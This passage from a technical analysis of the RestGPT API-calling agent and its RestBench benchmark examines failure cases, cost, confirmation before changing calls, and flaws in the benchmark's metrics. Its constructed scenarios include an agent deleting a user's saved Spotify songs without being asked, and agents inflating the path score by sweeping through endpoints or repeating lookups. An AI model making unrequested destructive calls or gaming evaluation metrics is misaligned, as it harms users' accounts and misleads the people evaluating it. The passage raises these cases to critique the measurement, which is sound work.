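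TMDB returned an episode with the id 1132654. RestGPT treated this as the *Witcher* episode, and the planner then asked for a photo of it. The invented number, 63926, was evidently valid for some show in TMDB, so there was no error for the caller to correct. The endpoint's name gave no sign of the mistake either, because the endpoint was suitable for looking up an episode. To detect the mistake, the planner would have had to check where 63926 came from, and its prompt contains no instruction to do that.

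The planner's sub-task may have contributed to the failure. The sub-task was to find the episode's id, but the only missing value was the show's id. This is a drawback of writing sub-tasks without seeing the endpoints.

The second instruction was to name the song now playing on Spotify. RestGPT's first call, to GET /me/player/currently-playing, returned the correct answer, "LOVE Destiny", and the song's id. The planner should have ended the run there, but it wrote another sub-task to get the name of the song with that id.

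The selector responded with a call to GET /tracks/{id}, though its prompt allows it to reply that no API call is needed. The caller included the title "LOVE Destiny" in its description of the request but still asked for the name of the song. The parser wrote code that extracted the name of the album instead of the track, and RestGPT told the user that the song was "A BEST".

The planner made an extra call when it should have stopped, and the parser then read the wrong field. Avoiding either mistake would have prevented the failure. The parser's code ran without an error, so it did not trigger the fallback. The planner had both names in its history when it wrote its final answer, and it gave the later one.

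In principle, the planner could have caught this error by comparing the two results, which gave different names for the same song. The *Witcher* error would have been harder to catch because nothing in the results contradicted the invented id.

### Cost and the number of endpoints

The division into modules makes RestGPT slow. In the limitations section of the first paper, Song and colleagues say that every loop needs at least four interactions with the language model, one for each module. The "Love Mariah" task takes four loops and a final message from the planner, so it requires at least 17 model outputs for four API calls. The request for Spielberg's war films took five API calls, so it required at least 21 outputs.

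Any retry adds to this total. In the August traces, the caller also writes a second message in each loop to report what the parser found, which probably brings the usual total to five.

Song and colleagues also concede that RestGPT can't handle an unlimited number of endpoints. The prompts for the caller and the parser include documentation only for the endpoints in the current plan, so they don't grow much as a service gets larger. But each time the selector makes a choice, its prompt has to fit the name and description of every endpoint. Song and colleagues suggest that future systems could first retrieve a smaller set of relevant endpoints, though if retrieval missed an endpoint that the task needed, the selector couldn't choose it.

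The August version of the paper has no limitations section, but it describes the same division of labour and the same selector, so both constraints still apply.

### What a user could check before a change

Many Spotify tasks change the user's account or player, so it matters whether a person can stop a mistaken request. RestGPT's design would make this fairly easy. Before each call, the selector outputs the endpoint and the purpose of the call, and the caller outputs the method, address and data. A developer could add a pause at this point and show the user this information.

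Neither version of the paper describes RestGPT pausing for confirmation before it changes something. None of the four printed prompts tells the model to ask for permission, and the caller's prompt allows it to use DELETE, POST and PUT. The setup guide in Song and colleagues' code repository describes only starting the program and entering the name of the service and an instruction.

The simplest safeguard would be to ask the user for approval before any call that doesn't use GET. In the "Love Mariah" task, the two lookups would run without approval, and RestGPT would pause before creating the playlist and again before adding the songs. A pause would also let the user stop an unnecessary call, like the one in the current-song failure, if it was about to change something.

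Approval would be less useful for checking ids. A user could confirm that a new playlist should be called "Love Mariah", but the request to add songs contains only a list of ids, which mean nothing to most people. The planner's sub-tasks in the August version often put names beside the ids, as in "Summertime Sadness by Lana Del Rey (1Ist)" (Song and colleagues replaced the real ids with fake ones). But the model writes those names itself, so if it put the right title beside the wrong id, the user would see the expected title and probably approve the request. A safer confirmation screen would look up each id again and show the name Spotify returned.

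## What matching an annotated path measures and misses

RestBench stores annotated paths instead of answers, so Song and colleagues scored runs with three metrics. Correct Path Rate compares the calls in a run with the annotated path, Success Rate depends on a human judge, and Δ Solution Length counts extra calls.

### The three metrics

A run's path is correct if it contains the gold path as a subsequence. All the gold calls must appear in the run, in the gold order, but other calls may come before, between or after them. If the gold path is $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and the run's calls are $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the path is correct when there are positions

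$$1 \le i_1 < i_2 < \dots < i_m \le n \quad \text{such that} \quad c_{i_k} = g_k \text{ for every } k$$

A program can check this in one pass by looking for the first gold call, then for the second somewhere after it, and so on. The gold path for the Dark Knight question contains GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits, whereas RestGPT sent GET /movie/155/credits. To treat these as the same endpoint, the program has to discard the id by replacing 155 with {movie_id} before it compares the calls.

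The Correct Path Rate is the share of instructions for which the model produces a correct path of API calls. The Success Rate is the share for which a human judges that the result fulfils the user's request. A run can pass one test and fail the other, and the two rates differed in the 2023 experiments.

Δ Solution Length is the mean number of calls beyond the length of the gold path, over successful instructions only:

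$$\Delta\,\text{Solution Length} = \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{i} \left(L^i_{\text{real}} - L^i_{\text{gold}}\right) \cdot \mathbb{I}(i, \text{success})$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of successful instructions, and $L^i_{\text{real}}$ and $L^i_{\text{gold}}$ are the numbers of calls in the run and in the gold path for instruction $i$. The last factor is 1 if the instruction succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose an agent succeeds on two instructions, using one call more than the gold path on the first and none extra on the second. Its Δ Solution Length is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it also made ten calls on a third instruction and failed, those calls would not count.

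### What the path rule captures

The three Dark Knight runs described earlier show the rule working well. The gold path is GET /search/movie, then GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits. LangChain's plan did not include the search and ReAct never requested the credits, so both paths count as incorrect. RestGPT made both calls, then an unnecessary one to get the actor's name. Its path counts as correct because the rule ignores extra calls.

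The required order helps to catch invented ids. An agent that requests a film's credits before searching for the film has most likely made up the id, and its path fails unless it requests the credits again after the search. An agent that never looks up the id fails too. In the *Witcher* run, RestGPT made up a show's id, and TMDB accepted it without an error. Any gold path for that request has to include a call that finds the show, and RestGPT made no such call, so its path is incorrect.

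The rule also allows an agent to recover from a mistake. In the June trace, RestGPT followed a rejected playlist request with a working one, and the rejected request doesn't make the path incorrect. Song and colleagues don't specify whether a rejected request can count as one of the gold calls. If it can, a path could be counted as correct even though Spotify refused the call that was supposed to complete the task.

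For a live service, the main advantage of matching a path is that the path can stay valid when the answer changes. The path stops working only if the service changes its endpoints, as Spotify later did.

### Right endpoints with the wrong values

The constructed cases below are hypothetical runs for testing the rule, not results from the RestGPT paper. The first is a run for the instruction "Who is the director of today's most trending movie?":

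```
Constructed case: wrong values

1. GET /trending/movie/week
     mistake:  the user asked about today, not this week

2. GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits
     mistake:  movie_id belongs to the second film in the list
```

The run gets the wrong list and then picks the wrong film from it. Its path still counts as correct because both calls are identical to the gold calls after the scorer restores the blanks.

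The same applies to values outside the address. The "Love Mariah" gold path begins with GET /search but doesn't include the search words. An agent could search for another singer, put three of that singer's songs in a playlist called "Love Mariah", and have a correct path.

RestGPT's failed attempt to name the current song is probably another case of a correct path with a wrong answer. The task needs only GET /me/player/currently-playing, and if that is the whole gold path, RestGPT matched it.

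One remedy is to annotate the values as well. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) gives each of more than 1,800 tasks a gold list of calls with all their arguments. Each call has a label that later calls can use to refer to its result. One task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The gold solution calculates the area of the square, divides it by 2, divides the result by pi and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564. The annotation shows which earlier output each step after the first uses.

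Written in a similar way, the gold path for the trending film would look like this:

```
Constructed annotation, with values

1. GET /trending/{media_type}/{time_window}     label: trending
     media_type   = movie
     time_window  = day

2. GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits
     movie_id     = id of the first film in "trending"
```

This would catch both mistakes in the constructed run. It doesn't include the film's actual id, so it would also remain valid tomorrow.

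However, a strict comparison of arguments could reject correct calls when an argument is free text. To find "Summertime Sadness" on Spotify, RestGPT searched for `track:Summertime Sadness artist:Lana Del Rey`. A search for the song's title followed by the singer's name would probably find the same song, but it would not match the annotation.

Basu and colleagues could also write such annotations more easily because their tools are Python functions for mathematics and general programming, which return the same output every time. They fixed the random seed for the functions that involve chance. RestBench's annotators would have had to describe values that depend on the date or the contents of a user's account. Annotating call paths by hand is already expensive without these values. Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *GOAT*, a method for generating training tasks automatically, that this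 cost limits the size of benchmarks such as RestBench.

### Calls that nobody asked for

Suppose an agent makes all four gold calls for the "Love Mariah" playlist and then uses DELETE /me/tracks to remove songs from the user's saved library. Under the subsequence rule, this path still counts as correct, because no later call can make a run incorrect once it contains the gold path.

If failed requests count, an agent could get a Correct Path Rate of 100% on Spotify without reading the instructions. It would only have to go through all 40 of RestBench's Spotify endpoints four times in the same order, making 160 calls, because that run would contain every possible path of up to four calls.

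Δ Solution Length measures extra calls but can't distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 tasks and makes one extra call on two of them, repeating a search in one and deleting the user's saved songs in the other. The average is 2/50, or 0.04 extra calls per task. If the judge notices the deletion and marks that run as a failure, the run is excluded and the average falls to 1/49, or about 0.02, which makes the agent appear more efficient.

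The average also hides extra calls because a route one call shorter than the gold path contributes −1, which cancels out an extra call on another task. Each agent's average also covers a different set of tasks, because it includes only the tasks that agent completed. An agent that completes only the one-call tasks could score 0, while a better agent that also completes the four-call tasks, with an occasional extra call, would have a worse score.

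Someone has to look at the account after the run to detect the deletion. The AppWorld benchmark (Trivedi et al., 2024) automates this check by simulating the applications. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models, describes the simulations as abstract versions of nine everyday applications, including Spotify, Gmail and Venmo. After a run, a program checks the final state of the database against several handwritten assertions. AppWorld's 750 tasks need 9.8 API calls on average, many more than any RestBench gold path.

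For "Love Mariah", the assertions might be that the account has one new playlist with that name, that it contains three songs, all by Mariah Carey, and that nothing else in the account has changed. The last assertion would catch the deletion. The agent could make its calls in any order that produced the right playlist.

The main drawback of state checks is that they require a simulated Spotify. According to *ProST*, AppWorld's engine has 1,780 unit tests of its own. A simulation doesn't break when the real Spotify changes, but it can't show whether an agent can cope with the current service. People also have to write the assertions for each task, and a set that covers only the playlist would miss damage elsewhere in the account. State checks would help little with the TMDB half of RestBench. Answering a question about a film's director doesn't change the database, so someone would still have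 to check the answer.

### Correct runs with incorrect paths

The path rule can also reject a run that does everything the user wanted. TMDB lets a caller request a film's details and credits together through GET /movie/{movie_id}. In a constructed run for the Dark Knight question, the agent finds the film with GET /search/movie, makes the combined request and reads Christian Bale's name in the response. It gets the right answer in two calls, the same number as the gold path, but its path counts as incorrect because it never called GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits.

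The results from *NESTFUL* show how often a strict comparison can have this effect. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4o produced the exact gold sequence on 28% of the tasks but reached the right answer on 60%, so it solved at least 32% with calls or arguments that differed from the annotation. Basu and colleagues attribute such gaps to alternative routes to the same answer. The proportion would probably be lower on RestBench, because NESTFUL's arithmetic problems often have several equivalent solutions and RestBench's rule ignores arguments and extra calls.

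A run can even use all the right endpoints and still fail because of their order. The instruction "Add Summertime Sadness by Lana Del Rey in my first playlist" needs two independent lookups before the song can be added. In the August trace, RestGPT looked up the playlist first. Song and colleagues publish this run in their paper without the gold path, but whichever order the annotators chose, a run in the other order fails. The table shows how three possible runs would score:

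| Calls in the run | If the gold path looks up the playlist first | If the gold path searches for the song first |
|---|---|---|
| Playlists, search, add | Correct | Incorrect |
| Search, playlists, add | Incorrect | Correct |
| Playlists, search, playlists, add | Correct | Correct |

The run in the last row fetches the list of playlists a second time for no reason, and it is the only run that passes under both gold paths. An agent can therefore improve its Correct Path Rate by repeating a lookup.

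The scorer could avoid this problem by storing which calls depend on which, instead of a single order. *NESTFUL*'s labels contain this information. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) represents a *NESTFUL* solution as a graph whose points are calls, with an arrow from one call to another if the second uses the first one's output. Calls with no arrows between them are independent and can run in parallel. In the "Summertime Sadness" task, an arrow would run from each lookup to the call that adds the song, and the scorer would accept any order that put the lookups before that call. Storing dependencies would not help with the combined TMDB request, which uses a different endpoint.

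Tasks in which one call needs the outputs of two earlier calls are also worth testing separately. Basu and colleagues found that models did fairly well when one call fed one other call, but significantly worse on these tasks. RestBench counts only path length, so its results don't separate a task in which two lookups feed a third call from a chain of three calls.

### What the human judges had to decide

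Song and colleagues needed human judges because matching the annotated path doesn't measure whether the user got what they wanted. A judge can accept the combined TMDB request but reject a playlist by the wrong singer or the album title that RestGPT gave as the name of a song.

The RestGPT paper counts a run as successful if the result fulfils the user's query, but it doesn't give the number of judges, their instructions or how often they agreed. It also doesn't explain whether they inspected the Spotify account or relied on the agent's final message. After the "Summertime Sadness" run, RestGPT told the user that it had added the song to a playlist named "My Pop", and a judge would have to open the playlist to confirm this. To notice that an agent had deleted something else, a judge would need to know what the account contained before the run. Judges would have to check answers about trending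 films on the same day.

The instructions can also be ambiguous. RestGPT treated "my first playlist" as the first one that Spotify returned, but a user might mean the first one they made. Spotify's list also includes playlists that the user follows, so the first result may belong to someone else.

RestGPT's answer to "Give me the number of movies directed by Sofia Coppola" is a clearer example. The parser listed 14 titles and RestGPT answered 14. The list includes early short films, such as *Lick the Star* and *Bed, Bath and Beyond*, and the Christmas special *A Very Murray Christmas*. It also includes *The Custom of the Country*, a project Coppola had announced but not made, and *Priscilla*, which had not yet premiered in August 2023, when the second version of the paper appeared with this run.

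If "movies" means everything for which TMDB credits her as director, 14 may be right. If it means feature films that had already come out, the answer was seven:

- *The Virgin Suicides*
- *Lost in Translation*
- *Marie Antoinette*
- *Somewhere*
- *The Bling Ring*
- *The Beguiled*
- *On the Rocks*

Song and colleagues present the run as accomplishing the instruction, so they evidently accepted 14. A stricter judge could reasonably have rejected it, and nothing in RestBench would settle the disagreement. An agent that filtered out the shorts and the unreleased work would follow the same path, but it might do better or worse on Success Rate depending on the judge.

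### Scoring the outcome

Another way to accept different routes is to write a reference answer and ignore the calls. Guo, Xu and colleagues do this for 600 queries in *MCP-AgentBench*. They chose not to annotate paths because a task often has several valid ones. Their agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services. A language model, o3-mini, compares the agent's answer with the reference and decides whether it passes. Its instructions are to focus on the user's main intent and disregard differences in format or length.

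Guo and colleagues tested this judge on 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with the majority of three human experts 91.67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.734. The three experts all agreed on 86.67% of the answers. The sample is small and comes from one model, but it gives some idea of how often human judges can differ on a pass or fail decision. Song and colleagues report no such figure for RestBench.

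A reference answer would have forced the annotators to choose between 7 and 14 for Sofia Coppola. It would also go out of date when she made another film, which is the problem that led Song and colleagues to annotate paths. For time-sensitive queries, the references in *MCP-AgentBench* give the answers that were correct when the annotators wrote them. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) is a set of 95 everyday tasks, and according to its abstract, its automatic evaluation is meant to be robust to both changing tasks and different solutions.

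*MCP-AgentBench* also leaves out tasks like "Love Mariah". Guo and colleagues kept 33 of 369 candidate servers, excluding any that had to remember changes from one query to the next, because such servers are difficult to reset before each test. Agents therefore have few opportunities to damage anything, so the benchmark can't test whether they would.

Scoring only the answer also can't show whether the model called the API, which matters most for easy factual questions. A model may already know that Christian Bale played the lead in *The Dark Knight* and give his name without making any calls, and its answer would be identical to one from TMDB. The instructions for o3-mini treat specific outside data in an answer as proof that the agent used a tool, but an agent can recall a well-known fact without one.

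### Scoring the calls and their parameters

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, returned to annotated calls partly for this reason. They argue that a final answer doesn't reveal whether a failure came from the wrong tool, the wrong order or the wrong parameters, and that a model can answer correctly from memory after calling the wrong tools. Their benchmark has 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools, and it scores several things separately:

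| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the agent used exactly the gold tools, by name |
| Inclusion | The proportion of the gold tools that the agent used |
| Usage | Whether the parameters match the gold parameters |
| Accuracy | Whether the final answer matches the reference, according to a language model |

In the constructed run for the trending film, the two endpoints would pass exact match, but the usage score would reflect the wrong values. The deletion after "Love Mariah" would fail exact match because it is not one of the gold tools. A harmless extra lookup would also fail, although RestBench's rule allows it. He et al. list redundant calls as a common type of failure. In one example, a model that needs information about an airport in Zurich also requests the codes of every airport.

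To deal with alternative routes, they removed most tools that duplicated another, so that each task would have a predictable solution. This isn't possible with a live service such as TMDB, whose endpoints overlap. Removing tools also didn't eliminate every alternative. On queries with dependent calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro used exactly the gold tools 80.7% of the time and gave the right answer 84.8% of the time, so it answered at least 4% of these queries correctly without an exact match.

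*TRAJECT-Bench* solves part of the ordering problem by storing independent calls as an unordered set. It stores dependent calls as a chain, in which each call feeds the next. The "Summertime Sadness" task fits neither format, because it has two independent lookups followed by a call that needs both results. He et al. left such mixed structures for future work.

The main test also differs from RestBench in how the model plans. As *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out, *TRAJECT-Bench* mostly has models predict all their calls at once, with all the tool descriptions in the prompt. This is closer to offline planning than to RestGPT's loop. *TRAJECT-Bench* also reports some tests with ReAct, in which the model could see each result before choosing the next call. On queries with dependent calls, Claude 4's exact match score rose from 0.819 to 0.849 when it used ReAct and searched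 again for suitable tools before each step.

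## What the 2023 experiments found

Song and colleagues applied these metrics to RestGPT and four other methods in the August 2023 version of their paper. RestGPT completed 75.0% of the TMDB tasks and 72.7% of the Spotify tasks. Reflexion, the best of the other methods, completed 52.0% and 59.6%. All five ran on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so the scores are not a guide to how current models perform.

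### The four baselines

The baselines included the offline planner and ReAct, both described earlier, as well as DEPS and Reflexion. DEPS ("Describe, Explain, Plan and Select") keeps revising its plan in response to feedback until the task is finished. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong in one attempt, keep the note in memory and try again.

Song and colleagues gave all four baselines RestGPT's executor, so the baselines differed from RestGPT mainly in how they planned and chose endpoints. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores are for Song and colleagues' reimplementations, so the offline row, for example, is not a test of HuggingGPT or Chameleon themselves.

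Song and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every method. They allowed DEPS at most 10 steps and Reflexion at most two attempts. They report no step limit for the other methods and don't mention repeating any runs.

On a live service such as Spotify, Reflexion's second attempt can start from a different account state, because the first may already have created a playlist or skipped a track. The paper doesn't specify whether the calls from both attempts count towards the metrics. If they do, Reflexion had two chances to match the gold path, and its failed first attempts would help to explain its large number of extra calls.

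### The main results

The table gives the published scores for the runs on text-davinci-003. "Path" is the Correct Path Rate, and "extra" is Δ Solution Length, the average number of calls beyond the gold path in successful runs.

| Method | TMDB success | Spotify success | TMDB path | Spotify path | TMDB extra | Spotify extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT | 75.0% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 74.5% | +0.55 | +0.25 |
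| Reflexion | 52.0% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 61.4% | +1.37 | +1.68 |
| ReAct | 44.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.1% | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DEPS | 38.0% | 19.3% | 43.0% | 43.8% | +1.20 | +1.74 |
| Offline | 29.0% | 14.5% | 33.0% | 36.4% | +1.52 | +1.10 |

RestGPT beat all four baselines on every metric for both services.

The offline planner and DEPS did much worse on Spotify than on TMDB, whereas ReAct and Reflexion did somewhat better. Song and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Harder Spotify tasks can't fully explain it, because then all the methods should have done worse. The offline planner's low scores are better evidence against planning everything in advance than the Dark Knight example, since all the methods used the same model and executor and attempted far more tasks.

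In the playlist case study, ReAct made six calls, two more than RestGPT. Two unnecessary calls were not typical of ReAct, whose successful Spotify runs averaged only 0.31 calls more than the gold path.

### How much could be chance

Song and colleagues report percentages without the underlying counts. The counts and 95% confidence intervals below were calculated from those percentages and do not appear in the paper. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, and show roughly which underlying success rates are compatible with each result.

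| Method | TMDB successes | TMDB interval | Spotify successes | Spotify interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT | 75 of 100 | 66–82% | 40 of 55 | 60–83% |
| Reflexion | 52 of 100 | 42–62% | 34 of 57 | 47–71% |
| ReAct | 44 of 100 | 35–54% | 30 of 55 | 42–67% |

On TMDB, RestGPT led Reflexion by 23 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 36, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On Spotify, it led by 13 points, with an interval of about −4 to 30. The Spotify results alone don't rule out that Reflexion was just as good.

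This calculation treats the two methods as if they had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, so comparing them task by task would probably give a narrower interval, but the paper doesn't include the individual results this requires. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of similar requests, although six researchers made them up.

The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the human judges. The paper gives few details about the judges and doesn't state whether they knew which method had produced a run. This matters because some results were open to interpretation, such as the count of Sofia Coppola's films, and a judge who knew that an answer came from RestGPT might have been more generous.

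A later paper gives a fuller description. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review code written by AI models. METR reports that it recruited the maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The maintainers also reviewed the original human solutions, which gives readers some idea of how strict the maintainers were.

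### Fifty-five Spotify tasks or 57

RestBench has 57 Spotify test tasks, but RestGPT's 72.7% success rate can't be a share of 57, because 41 successes would give 71.9% and 42 would give 73.7%. It matches 40 out of 55, so the Spotify denominators in the table above are not a typing error.

The other Spotify percentages, including those for the other versions of RestGPT discussed below, sort as follows:

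| Total that fits | Published percentages |
|---|---|
| 55 only | Offline: 14.5 and 36.4; ReAct success: 54.5; RestGPT: 72.7 and 74.5; RestGPT without parser: 47.3 and 52.7; RestGPT with ChatGPT, success: 69.1; RestGPT with Vicuna, success: 12.7 |
| 57 only | DEPS success: 19.3; Reflexion: 59.6 and 61.4 |
| Either | ReAct path: 49.1 |
| Neither | DEPS path: 43.8; RestGPT with ChatGPT, path: 72.3; RestGPT with Vicuna, path: 20.6 |

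The DEPS path rate is close to a possible result but doesn't match it, because 25 out of 57 is 43.86%, which rounds to 43.9%. The other two figures in the last row are not close to any possible result. The nearest to 20.6% are 20.0% and 21.1%.

Song and colleagues don't explain any of this. The split between methods suggests that DEPS and Reflexion ran on the full set and most of the other runs left out two tasks, but not which two. The effect on the main result is small. RestGPT's success rate on all 57 tasks would be 70.2% if it failed both missing tasks and 73.7% if it completed both, still above Reflexion's 59.6% in either case.

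Some of the averages for extra calls are also inconsistent with the number of completed tasks, even on TMDB, which has 100 tasks in total. RestGPT with Vicuna completed nine TMDB tasks, so its average must be a whole number of calls divided by nine. Ten extra calls would give 1.11 and eleven would give 1.22, but the published figure is 1.21. ReAct's average over 44 successes is given as 0.76, but the nearest possible values are 0.75 and 0.77. The discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but a reader can't reconstruct the published scores from the stated formula.

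In the code repository's setup guide, Song and colleagues provide commands for running the tasks but none for scoring the runs. One user asked how to calculate the Correct Path Rate, and the question is still marked as open in Ecosyste.ms' *Yifan-Song793/RestGPT issues and pull requests*, an index of problems and changes that users have submitted.

### Successes off the gold path

The success rate and the correct path rate must have disagreed on at least as many runs as the gap between them. A method with more successes than correct paths succeeded on some runs without following the gold path, while one with fewer followed the gold path on some runs and still failed.

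| Run | Successes | Correct paths | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestGPT with ChatGPT, TMDB | 68 | 65 | 3 successes without the gold path |
| ReAct, Spotify | 30 | 27 | 3 successes without the gold path |
| RestGPT, TMDB | 75 | 79 | 4 failures with the gold path |
| ReAct, TMDB | 44 | 57 | 13 failures with the gold path |
| Offline, Spotify | 8 | 20 | 12 failures with the gold path |

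These are minimums because the paper gives only the totals. In RestGPT's TMDB run, for instance, between 0 and 21 of the successful tasks could have been off the gold path. Each such success would add one to the number of tasks that followed the gold path but failed, up to a maximum of 25.

The paper doesn't list the tasks that succeeded without following the gold path. Some runs may have made the right calls in a different order or used an endpoint that the annotators hadn't thought of. A model might also have remembered a famous film's id and skipped the search, which would produce a correct answer but justify the failed path check. The gold paths may also contain mistakes. Ecosyste.ms lists a user's report of an incorrect solution in the Spotify data file, probably a typing error. If that error was present in August 2023 and the scorer compared the paths exactly, even a perfect run would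 have failed to match.

Song and colleagues suggest that the opposite case occurs when a method makes a correct plan but fails to execute it. Execution here must include sending the right values and reading the response correctly, since the path rule checks neither.

The executor can't be the whole explanation because the methods shared it. On Spotify, the offline planner had 12 more correct paths than successes, while RestGPT had one more. The offline planner often named the right endpoints, but it had to describe each call before any ids were available and could not respond when a call went wrong. RestGPT's selector writes the ids into its plan before the caller sends the request. This probably accounts for some of the difference, though it is hard to be sure without the individual runs.

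### ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna

Song and colleagues also ran RestGPT on three other language models: an early version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained further on conversations shared by users.

| Model running RestGPT | TMDB success | Spotify success | TMDB path | Spotify path | TMDB extra | Spotify extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
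| text-davinci-003 | 75.0% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 74.5% | +0.55 | +0.25 |
| ChatGPT | 68.0% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.3% | +0.72 | +0.28 |
| Vicuna-13B | 9.0% | 12.7% | 15.0% | 20.6% | +1.21 | +1.52 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

ChatGPT did slightly worse than text-davinci-003, by seven tasks on TMDB and two on Spotify. The interval for the TMDB difference runs from about −5 to 19 points, so the two models may have been equally good at these tasks.

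Song and colleagues tried all the official 13B versions of Llama 2 and found that none could understand the prompt and produce a valid plan. Llama 2's zero scores therefore evidently reflect its difficulty with RestGPT's prompts, and are weak evidence of whether it could choose the right endpoint if asked more simply. Song and colleagues had also developed the prompts with a different model as their default, and even GPT-4 had formatting trouble with them, as described earlier.

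Vicuna completed nine TMDB tasks and seven Spotify tasks. Only five TMDB tasks have a gold path of one call, so at least four of the nine it completed had a gold path of two or more. Song and colleagues nonetheless describe the tasks Vicuna completed as simple instructions.

The RestGPT paper concludes from the difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 that training on data generated by ChatGPT can teach a model to follow complicated prompts. That is plausible, and the jump from no valid plans to some is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the ChatGPT data caused the difference.

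### Which module failed

Song and colleagues sorted RestGPT's errors by the module in which they occurred. Most were in the planning stage, in either the planner or the API selector. The planner sometimes strayed from the goal after several rounds and stopped before completing the task. The selector sometimes chose the wrong endpoint or put a made-up id in the address, as it did in the *Witcher* run.

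This breakdown of errors by module is based on few cases. With text-davinci-003, RestGPT failed 25 TMDB tasks and 15 of the 55 Spotify tasks, which makes 40 errors if each failed task counts once.

The path rates are consistent with the finding that planning was the main problem. On TMDB, 21 of RestGPT's runs did not contain the gold path. If all 21 failed, they would account for 21 of the 25 failures, and the other four would have occurred on a correct path.

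Assigning an error to one module can be difficult. In both published failures, the *Witcher* run and the attempt to name the current song, the planner and another module seem to have contributed to the error. Song and colleagues don't explain how they classified runs with more than one fault.

ChatGPT made more planning errors than text-davinci-003, and often of the opposite kind, because it tended to keep planning after it had done what the user wanted. This fits its slightly higher average number of extra calls, although that average covers only the successful runs. Song and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's training for conversation, which encourages long replies. They did not test this explanation, and the stopping instructions may simply have suited text-davinci-003 better.

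### Longer paths and more endpoints

In one of two analyses of RestGPT under harder conditions, Song and colleagues grouped the RestBench tasks by the number of API calls in the gold path. All the methods did worse as the paths got longer. At four calls, the baselines did poorly on both services, while RestGPT still had a success rate of over 40%.

That last figure is based on two TMDB tasks and nine Spotify tasks. To score "over 40%", RestGPT must have completed at least one of the two TMDB tasks and at least four of the nine Spotify tasks. With exactly four, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 73%, which is too wide to support much of a claim about long chains. The TMDB result for one-call tasks is also weak because it is based on only five tasks. Only the groups with two and three calls, which contain 93 of the 100 TMDB tasks, are large enough to give a reasonable idea of the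 trend.

It is also unclear whether the decline comes from passing ids between calls or simply from having more calls that could fail. An agent that got each call right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 76% of two-call tasks and 57% of four-call tasks, even if chaining added no difficulty of its own.

The other analysis tested the effect of irrelevant endpoints. Song and colleagues picked 10 TMDB endpoints by hand and put together 15 instructions that could be completed with them. They then added more and more endpoints from TMDB's official API as distractors. The baselines got worse as the list grew, while RestGPT's performance hardly changed.

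This result makes sense because RestGPT's planner doesn't take the list of endpoints as input, so a longer list can't interfere with working out the next sub-task. The selector then has to match only one sub-task at a time to the list. An offline planner has to process the whole list while planning the whole task.

But the test had only 15 instructions, so each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The distractors also came from one service that RestGPT already handled well. The test therefore supports the claim that RestGPT can cope with a larger set of film endpoints, but Song and colleagues claim more than this when they say the results show "strong extensibility". They didn't test a service with thousands of endpoints, whose descriptions might not fit in the selector's prompt.

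### Removing the planner and the parser

Song and colleagues tested RestGPT's design most directly with ablations, in which they removed one part and ran the tasks again.

| Version | TMDB success | Spotify success | TMDB path | Spotify path | TMDB extra | Spotify extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RestGPT | 75.0% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 74.5% | +0.55 | +0.25 |
| Without planner | 44.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.1% | +0.76 | +0.31 |
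| Without parser | 46.0% | 47.3% | 53.0% | 52.7% | +0.60 | +0.24 |

The version without a parser has the model read each API response directly instead of writing code to extract the answer. In the version without a planner, the selector chooses endpoints directly, as in ReAct.

The ablation row without a planner has the same six numbers as the ReAct row in the main table because it is the same system, as Song and colleagues explain in a note to their table. The comparison with ReAct and the planner ablation are therefore a single piece of evidence.

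The parser mattered about as much as the planner, which Song and colleagues particularly emphasized. On TMDB, RestGPT had 46 successes without the parser and 44 without the planner. On Spotify, it had 26 without the parser and 30 without the planner. Neither difference is large enough to show which component mattered more.

Removing the parser also lowered the path rate, by 26 points on TMDB and about 22 on Spotify, although the planner and selector hadn't changed. When calls depend on earlier responses, misreading one can lead to a wrong next call. If the model overlooks a film's id, for example, the planner may request another search or stop. The Correct Path Rate therefore depends on how well a system reads responses as well as on how well it plans.

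#### Does separating the two decisions help?

Song and colleagues argue that the planner helps because it separates the decision about what to do next from the choice of an endpoint. The large gap between RestGPT and ReAct on TMDB, 31 points with the same model and executor, shows that something about the planner helped. It doesn't show that the separation was responsible, because taking out the planner removes several things at once:

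- One of the four model outputs in each loop disappears, so the system has less opportunity to reason before a call.
- The planner's judgement of whether the last result completed the sub-task, with its "continue" message, goes too.
- The model no longer sees the planner's worked examples.

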